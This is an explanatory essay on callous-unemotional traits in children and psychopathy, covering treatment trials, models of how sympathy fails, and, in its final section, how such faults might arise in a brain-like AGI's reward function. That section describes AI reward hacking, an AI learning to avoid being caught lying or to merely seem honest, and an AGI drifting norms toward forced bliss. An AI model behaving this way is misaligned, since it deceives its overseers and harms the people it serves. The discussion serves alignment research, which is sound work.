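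The relapse was also only partial. Three months after treatment, both groups were still better than before it, but the secondary children had lost most of their extra improvement and were again about as far behind the primary group as at the start. Before treatment, the secondary group was 1.14 standard deviations worse than the primary group on the frequency of bad behaviour and 1.03 worse on defiance. Three months after treatment, the gaps on these measures were between 0.75 and 1.11.

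The statistical model may have exaggerated even this loss. For these two measures, the researchers fitted a parabola to the scores. A parabola has to turn upwards after its lowest point, so children who improved quickly and then levelled off could look as if they were getting worse. The loss looks smaller when individual children are counted. Of those who finished treatment, 8 of 11 in the secondary group (73 percent) were in the normal range for defiance at follow-up, compared with 16 of 19 in the primary group (84 percent). One more secondary child in the normal range would almost have closed the gap.

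*Out of Sync* (Kaouar, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent evidence because it used observers as well as parents' ratings. The researchers filmed children with behaviour problems playing and tidying up with each parent. Coders who did not know which group a child was in rated how well parent and child coordinated their behaviour and how much they enjoyed each other's company. The researchers followed 175 of the families through standard or adapted PCIT.

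All the groups improved by similar amounts during treatment. Over the next three months, communication between fathers and children got worse in the secondary group and better in the primary group. Mothers' gains lasted overall, but at follow-up mothers and children in the secondary group communicated less harmoniously than those in the primary group. The gap was 1.03 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations based on the spread of pre-treatment scores. The reported effect size of 2.28 is far too large for this gap.

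This supports the idea that the secondary group has more trouble keeping its gains. But at follow-up, mothers of children who had behaviour problems *without* high CU traits also communicated less harmoniously with them than mothers in the primary group did with theirs, by 1.27 points. The unusual group may therefore be the calm callous children, who did especially well, rather than the anxious ones. The study came from the same research team and clinic as the 2023 comparison, and only 80 mothers and 55 fathers took part in the follow-up.

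Fleming and colleagues suspect that the emotional skills phase confused some parents. The earlier phases teach them to ignore a tantrum, while the third encourages them to respond to the child's feelings. A parent who sometimes ignores screaming and sometimes talks it through may accidentally reward it. Kaouar and colleagues propose instead that therapy changed what parents did more than how they felt about their child, so the warmth was hard to keep up once the coaching stopped. Clearer instructions about when to use each skill should prevent the relapse if Fleming's explanation is right, but parents would also need help with their resentment if Kaouar's is.

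### Trauma treatment and other trials

A treatment aimed at trauma would be the most informative for the two-route theory. *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)*, a German study protocol from 2026, notes that no treatment has been designed specifically for secondary CU traits. Kimonis thinks people with these traits should be a priority because they are at high risk of violence.

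Standard PCIT can reduce trauma symptoms, behaviour problems and further maltreatment among abused children, so it is a plausible starting point. But these results do not show whether treating trauma restores concern for others. A proper test would randomly assign callous teenagers of both variants to trauma therapy or another treatment, then measure both callousness and anxiety.

Other recent work shows that CU traits can change, but not in which variant. *Impact VR*, published in 2025, describes a trial of a short virtual-reality programme that teaches young people with conduct disorder to recognise emotions. The researchers randomly assigned 110 of them to the programme or a comparison treatment. Three months later, both the participants and their caregivers reported lower CU traits in the virtual-reality group. Reactive aggression also fell, but proactive aggression did not differ between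 the groups. The published comparison does not separate the variants, so the fall in reactive aggression might mean that the programme mainly helped anxious, reactive youths, but it could equally mean that the programme reduced angry outbursts in calm ones.

### Was Karpman right?

Karpman thought secondary patients were "decidedly approachable by psychotherapy", while primary ones offered "virtually nothing to work with". The evidence from young children does not fit this contrast. The calm callous children became less callous and better behaved, and kept their gains at least as well as the anxious ones.

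Fleming and colleagues call this a "resounding challenge" to Karpman, which is too strong for a study without an untreated group. Their therapy was also designed for the primary variant, so the comparison favoured the children Karpman thought untreatable. Karpman was writing about psychotherapy for psychiatric patients, which is very different from coaching the parents of four-year-olds. A callous adult who has spent decades exploiting people may be much harder to change. The results do undermine the inference that a trait is untreatable because it is inborn, which was always weak.

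His claim about the secondary variant remains largely untested. Anxious children improved during treatment, but so did calm ones, and neither study tested the kind of therapy he had in mind.

### Mechanisms and origins

Even a clear difference in treatment response would not show that the variants have different origins. Treatment acts on whatever keeps a problem going, which may have little to do with how it began. Glasses correct short sight whether someone inherited it or developed it through years of close work. Problems with the same cause can also need different treatments. The same streptococcal infection can leave one child with a sore throat and another with damaged heart valves.

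If trauma therapy made anxious callous teenagers kinder but did nothing for calm ones, it would be reasonable to conclude that different mechanisms maintain their callousness. The result would not show how that callousness began. Some of the anxious teenagers might have inherited a tendency to become overwhelmed by other people's distress, while others acquired it from violence at home, and learning to stay calm could help both groups.

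Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that if secondary callous-unemotional traits are an adaptation to adversity, therapists may need to address the child's environment and anxiety, while children with primary traits may benefit more from work on their insensitivity to emotion. A therapist could follow this advice without knowing what caused a child's callousness, as long as anxiety or insensitivity to emotion is helping to maintain it.

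Similar responses to treatment are also ambiguous, because the adapted therapy has several parts. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the emotional skills phase might teach calm children to notice distress and let anxious children get used to distress they had been avoiding. Both groups would then become less callous, but for different reasons. Researchers could test this by giving some children only training in noticing emotions and others only gradual exposure to them, with both variants in each group. If calm children improved mainly with the first and anxious children mainly with the second, that would be strong evidence of different mechanisms. Learning whether those mechanisms were inherited or acquired would still require genetic studies and records from before the children became callous.

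## Which component failures can produce uncaring behaviour

To treat the mechanism behind someone's callousness, a therapist has to know which mechanisms can fail. Caring about another person takes several steps, and someone who fails at any one of them may do nothing while the other person suffers.

Suppose a man is waiting for a train when a woman near him sits down on the platform, pale and sweating. Six things have to happen before he helps her.

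| What has to happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| He notices her | He is looking at his phone |
| He registers her as a person | He sees an obstacle and steps around it |
| He reads her state | He thinks she is resting |
| Her state moves him | He sees that she is ill and feels nothing |
| He wants her to feel better | He feels awful and wants to get away, or he hates her and is pleased |
| That wish outweighs his other aims | He would like to help, but he has a job interview and catches his train |

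Every case would look much the same to a witness, who would see a man walk past a sick woman. One incident does not make someone callous, but any of these failures could produce the callous phenotype if it happened often enough. Even a man with normal sympathy would look callous if he always put other goals ahead of helping.

### A hypothetical circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for most of these steps. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he describes a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which works roughly like this:

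1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a human being, and turn on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) Through learning, the mere thought of an absent friend comes to turn it on too.
2. The flag briefly draws attention away from the sensations of one's own body. If the idea of pain is active in the brain at that moment, it probably concerns the other person. The brain has already learned to connect that idea with real pain, so the circuit receives a signal that the other person seems to be hurting.
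3. A "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" setting determines the sign. A friend's pain feels bad and a friend's pleasure feels good. With an enemy it is the other way round.
4. Physiological arousal multiplies the result. Arousal jumps for a moment when people recognise someone who matters to them, so they react more strongly to the mood of their boss than to the mood of a neighbour they like just as much.

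Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned associations, but he calls the circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting. His proposal is therefore useful for identifying possible failures, but it is not evidence that they occur.

*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

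| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward comes from the same circuit. Eye contact activates this circuit strongly, and someone looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want that person to feel good about *you* as well as to feel good in general. Imagining their reaction gives a weaker form of the same reward. Byrnes thinks this explains much of why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire.

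Approval Reward could make up for weak sympathy. A man who feels nothing for the sick woman might still help her because other passengers are watching, or because he likes to imagine his friends hearing about it. But if his friends admire ruthlessness, the same drive would discourage him from helping. So if Byrnes is right, lasting callousness may often require both weak sympathy and a desire for approval that is weak or directed at the wrong people.

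### Five ways sympathy can fail to fire

Byrnes lists five situations in which someone else's suffering produces little or no Sympathy Reward:

- You are not thinking about the person.
- You are thinking about them, but not as a person. You might be looking at a deformity instead of their face, or see them as a kind of machine.
- You see them as an enemy, so their suffering feels good.
- They seem unimportant, so your arousal stays low. This weakens sympathy but does not remove it.
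- You believe they are fine when they are not.

The list covers every failure on the railway platform except the job interview, where sympathy works but loses to another aim.

People also have a motive to bring these failures about. Sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant, and looking away or deciding that the victim deserved the pain ends that feeling as surely as helping does. Byrnes is puzzled that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests three reasons: people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, they love their friends, and anxiety holds their attention on whatever is upsetting them.

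The motive to look away should grow with the distress. Byrnes compares this to finding litter in a park, where a person may pick up one piece but will sit somewhere else if there is a dumpster's worth. Someone who finds other people's pain unbearable may likewise learn to shut them out, and end up as unhelpful as someone who never felt anything. In his circuit, very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself.

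Byrnes wondered why psychiatrists have not described this, if it happens. Kerig's theory of numbing and Kimonis's theory of overload come close to describing it, but in both, harsh treatment helps cause the problem, while Byrnes's version requires only an unusually strong reaction.

### His guess about sociopaths

Byrnes also guesses, with low confidence, that antisocial personality disorder covers two groups, one with constitutionally low arousal and the other with what is basically an anger disorder. The public usually calls people in the low-arousal group sociopaths. Low arousal would shrink both their Sympathy Reward and their Approval Reward but leave hunger and most other drives at normal strength. For example, they could beg for pity whenever it was useful, because looking pathetic would not embarrass them.

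This only loosely resembles the division between calm and anxious callous people. Many people in the anger group may not be callous, because the diagnosis rests mainly on rule-breaking. Anger is also different from anxiety, although people with the secondary variant often have high levels of both.

Byrnes's explanation of the low-arousal group works only if arousal amplifies social feelings and little else. Yet in 2024 he raised a "more elegant possibility", that arousal makes everything good seem better and everything bad seem worse. In that case, people with low arousal should also care less about food and money, which does not seem to fit sociopaths well.

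His views on childhood fit the trauma route badly. Mainly because of research on heritability, he generally attributes personality differences between adults in the same culture to the strength of their innate drives rather than their upbringing. He accepts that a bad experience can be the immediate cause of an adult's problems, but he suspects that some people are prone to such experiences and would have had a similar one in another family. The trauma route requires that a different family would have spared the child.

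The twin studies give Byrnes some support, since callousness seems to be highly heritable even in anxious children. The evidence for his view is weaker for maltreatment itself, because Dahoun and colleagues attributed well under half of the differences in maltreatment to children's genes. The family a child is born into could explain much of the rest.

### One theft, four causes

A small model shows how different faults can lead to the same choice. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A man has a chance to steal from a colleague's bag. The money is worth 4 points to him, and she would suffer 8 points of distress. He steals if this total is above zero:

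total = gain − (sign × arousal × distress he perceives × attention)

The sign is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. The sign and the multiplication by arousal come from Byrnes's circuit. Attention is 1 if the man keeps thinking about the victim. Suppose anyone whose reaction would exceed 12 points looks away, which cuts attention to 0.1.

| | Sign | Arousal | Distress he perceives | Attention | Total | Does he steal? |
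|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | +1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | −4 | No |
| Low arousal | +1 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Misreads her | +1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Sees her as an enemy | −1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| Looks away | +1 | 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 2.4 | Yes |

The man with low arousal and the man who looks away get the same total. But the first barely reacts to distress, while the second would have reacted twice as strongly as an ordinary man if he had kept thinking about the woman in distress.

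The four thieves behave differently when the situation changes. The next table covers three situations. In the first, the money is worth nothing to them. In the second, it is worth 4 points again, but the woman would suffer only 5 points of distress. In the third, she would suffer 8 points, and somebody tells each man exactly how she would feel.

| Total when... | There is nothing to gain | She would suffer less | He knows how she would feel |
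|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | −8 | −1 | −4 |
| Low arousal | −1.6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Misreads her | −2 | 2.75 | −4 |
| Sees her as an enemy | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Looks away | −1.6 | −6 | 2.4 |

Only the man who sees the woman as an enemy would steal her bag for no gain, and learning the truth about her would stop only the man who had misread her. The man who looks away behaves most strangely, because he robs a victim who would suffer a lot but not one who would suffer a little. If her distress would be milder, his reaction is 10 points, which he can tolerate, so he keeps thinking about her and doesn't take the bag.

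The 12-point limit is arbitrary, but the model needs something like it. Without a limit, the ordinary man could also look away, feel 0.8 points of distress instead of 8, and take the money. This is Byrnes's puzzle about why people pay attention to suffering at all.

### Taking another person's view without trying

Psychologists have tested several of these steps in psychopathic people, but seldom in the two variants separately. In 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested one of the earliest steps in 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. On some trials he had to say whether a given number matched the number of dots he could see, and on others whether it matched the number the figure could see.

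Sometimes dots appeared behind the figure, so its view differed from the participant's. Most people then slow down even when they only have to report their own view, as if they cannot help working out what the figure sees. Psychologists call this *altercentric interference*. Prisoners with higher PCL-R scores showed less of it, but when they had to report the figure's view, their own view interfered as much as it did for anyone else. *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (Neuroscience News, 2018) reports that the prisoners with the weakest altercentric interference tended to have more assault charges.

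Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take someone else's perspective on purpose but don't do it automatically. This would explain how the same man can be a skilled manipulator and also seem oblivious to the people around him.

Other psychologists doubt that the task measures perspective-taking. The figure may simply direct attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (2018) reports that arrows and two-coloured blocks also produced the effect, although a human figure produced the largest effect. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* (2022) reports no automatic effect in children or adults when the task was simpler. The psychopathic prisoners may therefore just have been harder to distract.

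Even if the result does concern perspective-taking, it is about what another person sees, not what they feel. Byrnes's circuit responds only to feelings, so a fault in it would not directly cause this result. He suggests an indirect link, in which people who get almost no reward from empathy spend a lifetime not practising it. In that case, not caring about other people would cause the failure to notice their perspectives, and training someone to notice would do little good.

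The prison study did not sort the men by anxiety. *Egocentric Perceptions of the Environment in Primary, but not Secondary, Psychopathy* (2013) measured primary and secondary psychopathic traits in 80 students, so despite its title it does not compare calm callous people with anxious ones either.

### Knowing what someone feels without feeling it

Comparison with autism makes it easier to distinguish misreading people from not being moved by them. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) point out that autistic boys and boys with psychopathic tendencies can both seem uncaring. In their study, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored near the maximum on a test of working out what other people were thinking, while the autistic boys scored lower.

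Lockwood and colleagues found the same division in 110 young adults (*Dissecting empathy*, 2013). Psychopathic traits were associated with sharing other people's feelings less, but not with trouble taking their perspective. Autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024) reports that people who had difficulty identifying their own emotions also shared other people's feelings less, whatever their level of psychopathic traits. Byrnes suspects that this difficulty often starts as a habit of avoiding one's own painful emotions, so it could be a separate route to callousness.

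Whether callous people read others well is less certain. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025) showed 92 healthy young adults a film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Participants who scored higher for meanness made fewer mistakes. This contradicts a 2023 meta-analysis by Song and colleagues, which linked psychopathic traits to more mistakes.

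The meanness scores in the film study look wrong, however. The questionnaire's usual maximum for meanness is 57, and healthy young adults normally score near the bottom of the scale. These mostly female students and volunteers averaged 44, and at least one scored the maximum. The researchers may have scored the answers backwards. If so, the meaner participants made *more* mistakes, and the study agrees with the meta-analysis.

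The evidence that callous people are unmoved by other people's pain is more consistent. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024) reports on 100 female students who looked at pictures of injuries while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One brain wave, which grows when something matters to the viewer, was smaller in the more callous students when they imagined the injury happening to someone else, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves. The pictures were the same in both cases, so difficulty recognising injuries or a general lack of interest cannot explain the difference.

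### Learning from punishment

A person can feel bad about hurting someone and still do it again. Someone who learns poorly from punishment would build up little reluctance to hurt others, however unpleasant he found their distress at the time.

Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested this kind of learning in 19 psychopathic people and 21 others. Eight numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, ten times each. Pressing a key won points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four, in amounts of 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000. Participants had to learn by trial and error which numbers not to press the key for.

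Both groups learned to press for the winning numbers about equally well, but the psychopathic group pressed more often for the losing ones. The comparison group made fewer mistakes when the loss was bigger, while the size of the loss did not affect how many mistakes the psychopathic group made.

Low arousal does not explain this well. If it weakens every feeling, the psychopathic group should also have cared less about winning. If it weakens only social feelings, they should have learned normally from losing points, because nobody else was in the game. *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths* reports lower heart rates after punishment in psychopathic prisoners, where the researchers had expected higher ones, which is some evidence of a weak bodily reaction to losses. But Byrnes's theory does not explain why losses should affect such people less than wins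 do.

The problem may not be specific to psychopathy either. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) used the same task to compare 17 psychopathic violent offenders, 28 violent offenders who were not psychopathic, and 21 people with no criminal record. The psychopathic offenders pressed for losing numbers no more often than the other offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to do so more often than the non-offenders, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study gives no evidence that psychopathic offenders differ from other violent men in this respect, though with groups this small it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

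An older experiment suggests that the problem lies in competing aims. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), 60 prisoners played a similar game for money. The psychopathic men made more mistakes than the others when they could both win and lose, but they learned from punishment just as well when their only goal was to avoid losing. This is closest to the example of the man on the platform with the job interview, whose concern is real but who wants something else more.

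The best link to the primary variant comes from *Approach and avoidance* (Arnett and Smith, 1997), a study of psychopathic offenders with low anxiety. In the first experiment, heart rates and response speeds suggested that these men are strongly drawn to rewards and have trouble changing course while pursuing one. A second experiment did not clearly support that explanation or any other.

An animal or person can also mind a punishment without realising what caused it. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that rats that ignored a punishment disliked it no less than other rats did, but had failed to connect it with their own behaviour. The human equivalent would be a man who hates seeing his colleagues upset but never notices that his jokes upset them. Measuring how strongly he reacts to distress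 would not reveal this fault, because his reaction is normal.

### Enjoying cruelty

Some people go beyond indifference and seem to like hurting others. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 people online, and then 110 men in London, how far they agreed with statements such as "I enjoy embarrassing others". Agreement correlated strongly with psychopathic traits, at 0.70 online and 0.58 in London. Online participants with more psychopathic traits also said they got less enjoyment from being kind (−0.45), but in London this link was weak and not significant (−0.19).

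These correlations probably exaggerate the connection, because both questionnaires rely on people admitting to nasty attitudes. The cruelty scale also covers using people for personal gain, which someone could enjoy without enjoying the victim's pain. Foulkes and colleagues say that the attraction might be power over the victim rather than the suffering.

Brain scans provide similar but inconclusive evidence. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The ventral striatum was more active in the highly psychopathic men when they imagined other people in pain, according to *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a summary from the support organisation Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy. This region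 is active during pleasure but also during the pursuit of goals more generally, so the scans cannot show that the men were enjoying themselves.

Low arousal cannot easily explain cruelty. In Byrnes's circuit, it would weaken the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer as much as the pain of seeing a friend suffer, so it should make people indifferent rather than sadistic. Cruelty would require either that the circuit class others as enemies or that the person have a separate motive. Byrnes proposes such a motive, a "drive to feel feared", which would fit the idea that cruel people want power.

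The same questionnaires raise a problem for Byrnes's view that sociopaths have little Approval Reward. People with more of the callous traits enjoyed admiration about as much as anyone else (correlations of 0.01 and 0.06), and manipulative people enjoyed it slightly more, perhaps because it is useful to them. Byrnes could answer with his prediction that people with low arousal will care more about status than compassion, because eye contact is strong enough to stir them but someone else's quiet misery is not. This answer would preserve his theory, but he would have to give up the claim that both rewards are equally weak.

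### Matching the failures to the variants

The primary variant fits a failure to respond emotionally. Its amygdala and startle responses are weak, as the low-arousal explanation would predict. Its weak automatic perspective-taking could result from years of not caring. A strong pull towards rewards could also explain the uncaring behaviour, and both could easily occur in the same person.

There is only poor evidence that the secondary variant comes from looking away from overwhelming distress, though this is the obvious explanation. In the dot-probe experiment, the anxious boys paid more attention to distress than the calm ones, and in the film experiment, the anxious callous children showed no sign of numbness. Byrnes's own suggestion that anxiety holds attention on upsetting things also counts against this explanation. Looking away might start later than the quarter of a second for which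 the boys saw the pictures, or happen only with people they know, but nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

Seeing other people as enemies may be a better explanation. A child who lives with a violent adult has good reason to expect harm from people, and a teenager who is quick to see enemies would have the angry outbursts common in the secondary variant. An inherited tendency to anger could have the same effect without abuse. Either way, the teenager should still feel normal sympathy for the few people he trusts. This explanation is wrong if he is equally cold to everyone, but if he is brutal at school and gentle with his little sister, his sympathy is intact and the problem is whom he counts as a friend.

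Several failures match neither variant. Misreading people is more typical of autism, and people with no psychopathic traits at all can fail to see someone as a person. In an earlier experiment with the dot task, for instance, White participants took a White figure's perspective more often than a Black figure's. Calm and anxious people alike can fail to connect their actions with someone's tears, or belong to a group that admires cruelty. It is not yet clear whether enjoyment of cruelty matches either variant, because Foulkes and colleagues did not measure anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire would still sort all these people into primary and secondary groups, without identifying the failure behind each person's behaviour.

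## Diagnosing a faulty social drive in an AGI

Several different faults could make an AGI callous, just as several could make a patient callous. Unlike a clinician, the AGI's programmers could, for example, read the reward function or run a thousand copies of the system. But they would also have to consider that nothing has broken. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be callous unless its programmers deliberately prevent it.

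### Why callousness would be the default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI that founded a company and ran it for years could not be choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds the right ones. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it has goals about the future and searches for actions that achieve them. A brain-like AGI would find its actions by searching.

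A search like this settles on whatever earns reward. If programmers reward an AGI when its user is happy, drugging the user would also earn the reward. If they penalise lying, they can only penalise the lies they catch, so the AGI learns to avoid getting caught. Developers have seen harmless versions of this for years. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes mentions a boat in the game *Coast Runners* that scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the race course.

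Understanding people would not make such a system kinder. In an example from Byrnes, an observer with no social drives sees a man called Ahmed in a queue. The observer learns that people in this queue get ice cream and that nobody minds, and he joins it if he wants ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do as Ahmed does, especially if they like him, which Byrnes attributes to the human reward function. Similarly, someone can understand suffering without wanting to prevent it, as when a hunter works out exactly what a deer is afraid of and uses that knowledge to kill it.

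Rewarding good conduct might not produce kindness. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following rules. A person with Approval Reward, however, can take pride in an honest act that nobody will see. Byrnes suggests this is because the human reward function responds to the person's own thoughts, and he says nobody yet knows how to program a reward function that does this.

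An obvious objection is that today's language models are mostly considerate, though nobody wrote a sympathy drive for them. Byrnes accepts that their behavior is some evidence of real niceness. He attributes it to imitation, because these models first learn to predict human writing and then produce text the same way. But he thinks imitation can't get an AI far beyond what humans already know, so he expects developers to turn eventually to goal-directed search, which would make their AIs callous.

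One reader replied that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, and that a good enough imitator of humans would also imitate how they invent things. Byrnes answered by asking whether millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years, would develop new sciences as humanity did. There would have to be some way to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only goal-directed selection could do that without errors piling up. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

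That answer is speculative, and his claim that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation becomes harder to defend as developers scale up reinforcement learning. His narrower claim is much more secure. If a reward function omits people's welfare, a system that learns only from it has no reason to care about them except as a means to something else.

### What Byrnes would copy from humans

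In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that programmers have already built a ruthless, brain-like AGI and asked him what code to write. He would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two drives that apply to enemies, most simply by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He argues that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims is reason enough.

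An AGI that never felt spite might misread spiteful people, because in Byrnes's circuit a person registers someone else's emotion partly through a brief echo of the same emotion in themselves. He suggests that the AGI may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or a workaround not based on biology.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, since it makes people respect others' preferences and take pride in following norms. He has three main worries about combining the two rewards.

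The innate detectors in Byrnes's circuit leave many doubtful cases about who counts as a person. Some people, for example, care about flies. An AGI with detectors that were too narrow might care about humans as little as humans care about bacteria, while one with detectors that were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and let animals benefit from people's concern for them.

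When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would ever catch, so its honesty might disappear. But he also dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he's right. He concludes that pride in being honest can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the AGI develops that pride in the right way. Learning to *seem* honest is probably easier, because people react immediately to how the AGI comes across.

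An AGI that wanted universal bliss and also wanted to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed forced bliss, so that its sympathy prevailed in the long run. Byrnes replies more hopefully that an AGI with foresight would notice the drift and object to it. He adds that a very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and a very weak one would have no effect, so some range in between should be safe. Nobody knows where that range is, or whether it stays the same as the AGI becomes more capable.

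Byrnes is not confident in any of this. He favours an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the situation and tell people what it found. He expects even that plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### One fault for each form of psychopathy?

An earlier proposal drew directly on experiments with psychopathic people. Cameron Berg, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, published *Computational signatures of psychopathy* on the discussion site LessWrong on 19 December 2022. He assigned one main fault to each form of psychopathy and proposed a remedy for each fault.

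| | "Primary" | "Secondary" |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | emotional detachment, manipulation, lack of guilt | impulsive, aggressive and antisocial behaviour |
| Proposed fault | taking other people's perspective is optional | poor learning from punishment |
| Main evidence | the 2018 dot experiment with prisoners | the 2004 game with winning and losing numbers |
| Remedy for AI | predict how every action would affect people, and never let the system skip this step | make sure the system learns to avoid things as well as it learns to pursue them |

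Berg illustrates the first remedy with someone who wants to tell a friend that he has just said something stupid. Most people foresee without trying that this would hurt the friend, so they say something else. Berg wants an AI to make this kind of prediction before every action that could affect anyone, and to take it into account when deciding what to do.

On the second remedy, he gives reasons developers might neglect avoidance. Punishing a system that may have feelings looks cruel, avoidance may be harder to build, and it is easier to specify what a system should do than everything it shouldn't.

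Berg uses "primary" and "secondary" for the two sets of PCL-R traits, so research on calm and anxious callous people does not support his pairing. He cites Sethi's brain-imaging study for the terms, but Sethi's team divided people by anxiety. The two experiments don't clearly support the pairing either, because the results he presents compare people by overall level of psychopathy, and he infers the link between each result and one set of traits. He does say that neither fault explains everything.

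His first remedy also works only if the AI already treats people's hurt as bad, and he doesn't supply a way to ensure that. Otherwise, predicting that a remark will hurt someone won't stop the AI from making it, and compulsory perspective-taking would produce a more skilful manipulator. Berg's plan includes combining the predictions with the AI's own values, but Byrnes considers the problem of getting the right values into the AI unsolved.

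The second remedy does not fit current systems well, as Berg recognises. In most reinforcement learning, a punishment is a negative number, and the same mechanism learns from both gains and losses. A fault that affects only punishment could arise if future systems develop separate mechanisms for approach and avoidance, as he thinks the brain has.

Byrnes replied in the comments that words like "deficit" and "impaired" assume something is broken. He doesn't enjoy scary films and most people do, but nobody would conclude that a part of his brain is faulty. Psychopathic people may likewise have ordinary machinery with some unusual settings. In the 2004 game, they may have found losing points less unpleasant than other people do, or pressed the key partly for fun. He suspects they would beat everyone else at a game where fear of losses was a handicap.

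The difference between a broken part and a dial at the wrong setting matters in practice to a programmer. A broken part might turn up as an error in the code, such as a function that never runs. A dial at the wrong setting would be a number like 0.05 where 0.5 would have been better, in code that runs exactly as its author intended.

### Six faults and how to tell them apart

Suppose a brain-like AGI runs a warehouse. One of the packers has hurt her back and is obviously in pain, but the AGI keeps sending her the heaviest crates because that gets them out fastest. Its programmers thought they had given it a working sympathy drive. They also kept a log of every reward and how much of it came from each drive.

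The table shows what investigators could expect from each of six faults if the AGI does not know it is under investigation. After an intervention changes the reward function, the AGI needs time to learn from the new rewards.

| Fault | Behaviour | Intervention | Reward log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | It helps people only when this serves another goal | Making sympathy ten times stronger changes nothing | No sympathy entries for anyone |
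| Too weak | It helps when helping costs almost nothing | Making sympathy ten times stronger makes it help | Entries at the right moments, all tiny |
| Reversed | It hurts people even at some cost to its other goals | Correcting the sign makes it help | Gains when people suffer |
| Not triggered | It is considerate to some people and ignores others | Showing it the packer's face and voice, instead of her output figures, makes it help | Normal entries for some people, and none for others whose distress was in its data |
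| Evaded through learning | It avoids finding out how people feel | Making the information unavoidable produces a strong reaction | Large losses early in training, then fewer and fewer |
| Outweighed | It helps once it has met its shipping target | Removing the reward for shipping makes it help | Normal losses from her pain, with larger gains from shipping |

No single kind of record is enough to diagnose a faulty social drive. An AGI with no sympathy drive and one that has learned to avoid upsetting information might both have an empty log for the past month. The programmers would have to check the training history, where only the second system would have a record of large losses. They would also need to know what information each system had, because a missing entry is weak evidence of a fault if the AGI could not have known that someone was in pain.

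A social drive that is too weak is especially hard to distinguish from one that another goal outweighs. In an invented example, an AGI that sends a packer a heavy crate earns reward for shipping it and loses some for her pain. Turning off the heating near her bench distresses her just as much, but earns the AGI a small reward for saving electricity.

| | Shipping reward | Loss from her distress | Total for the crate | Electricity reward | Total for the heating |
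|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 6 | −9 | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| Sympathy too weak | 6 | −0.9 | 5.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Shipping too strong | 60 | −9 | 51 | 3 | −6 |

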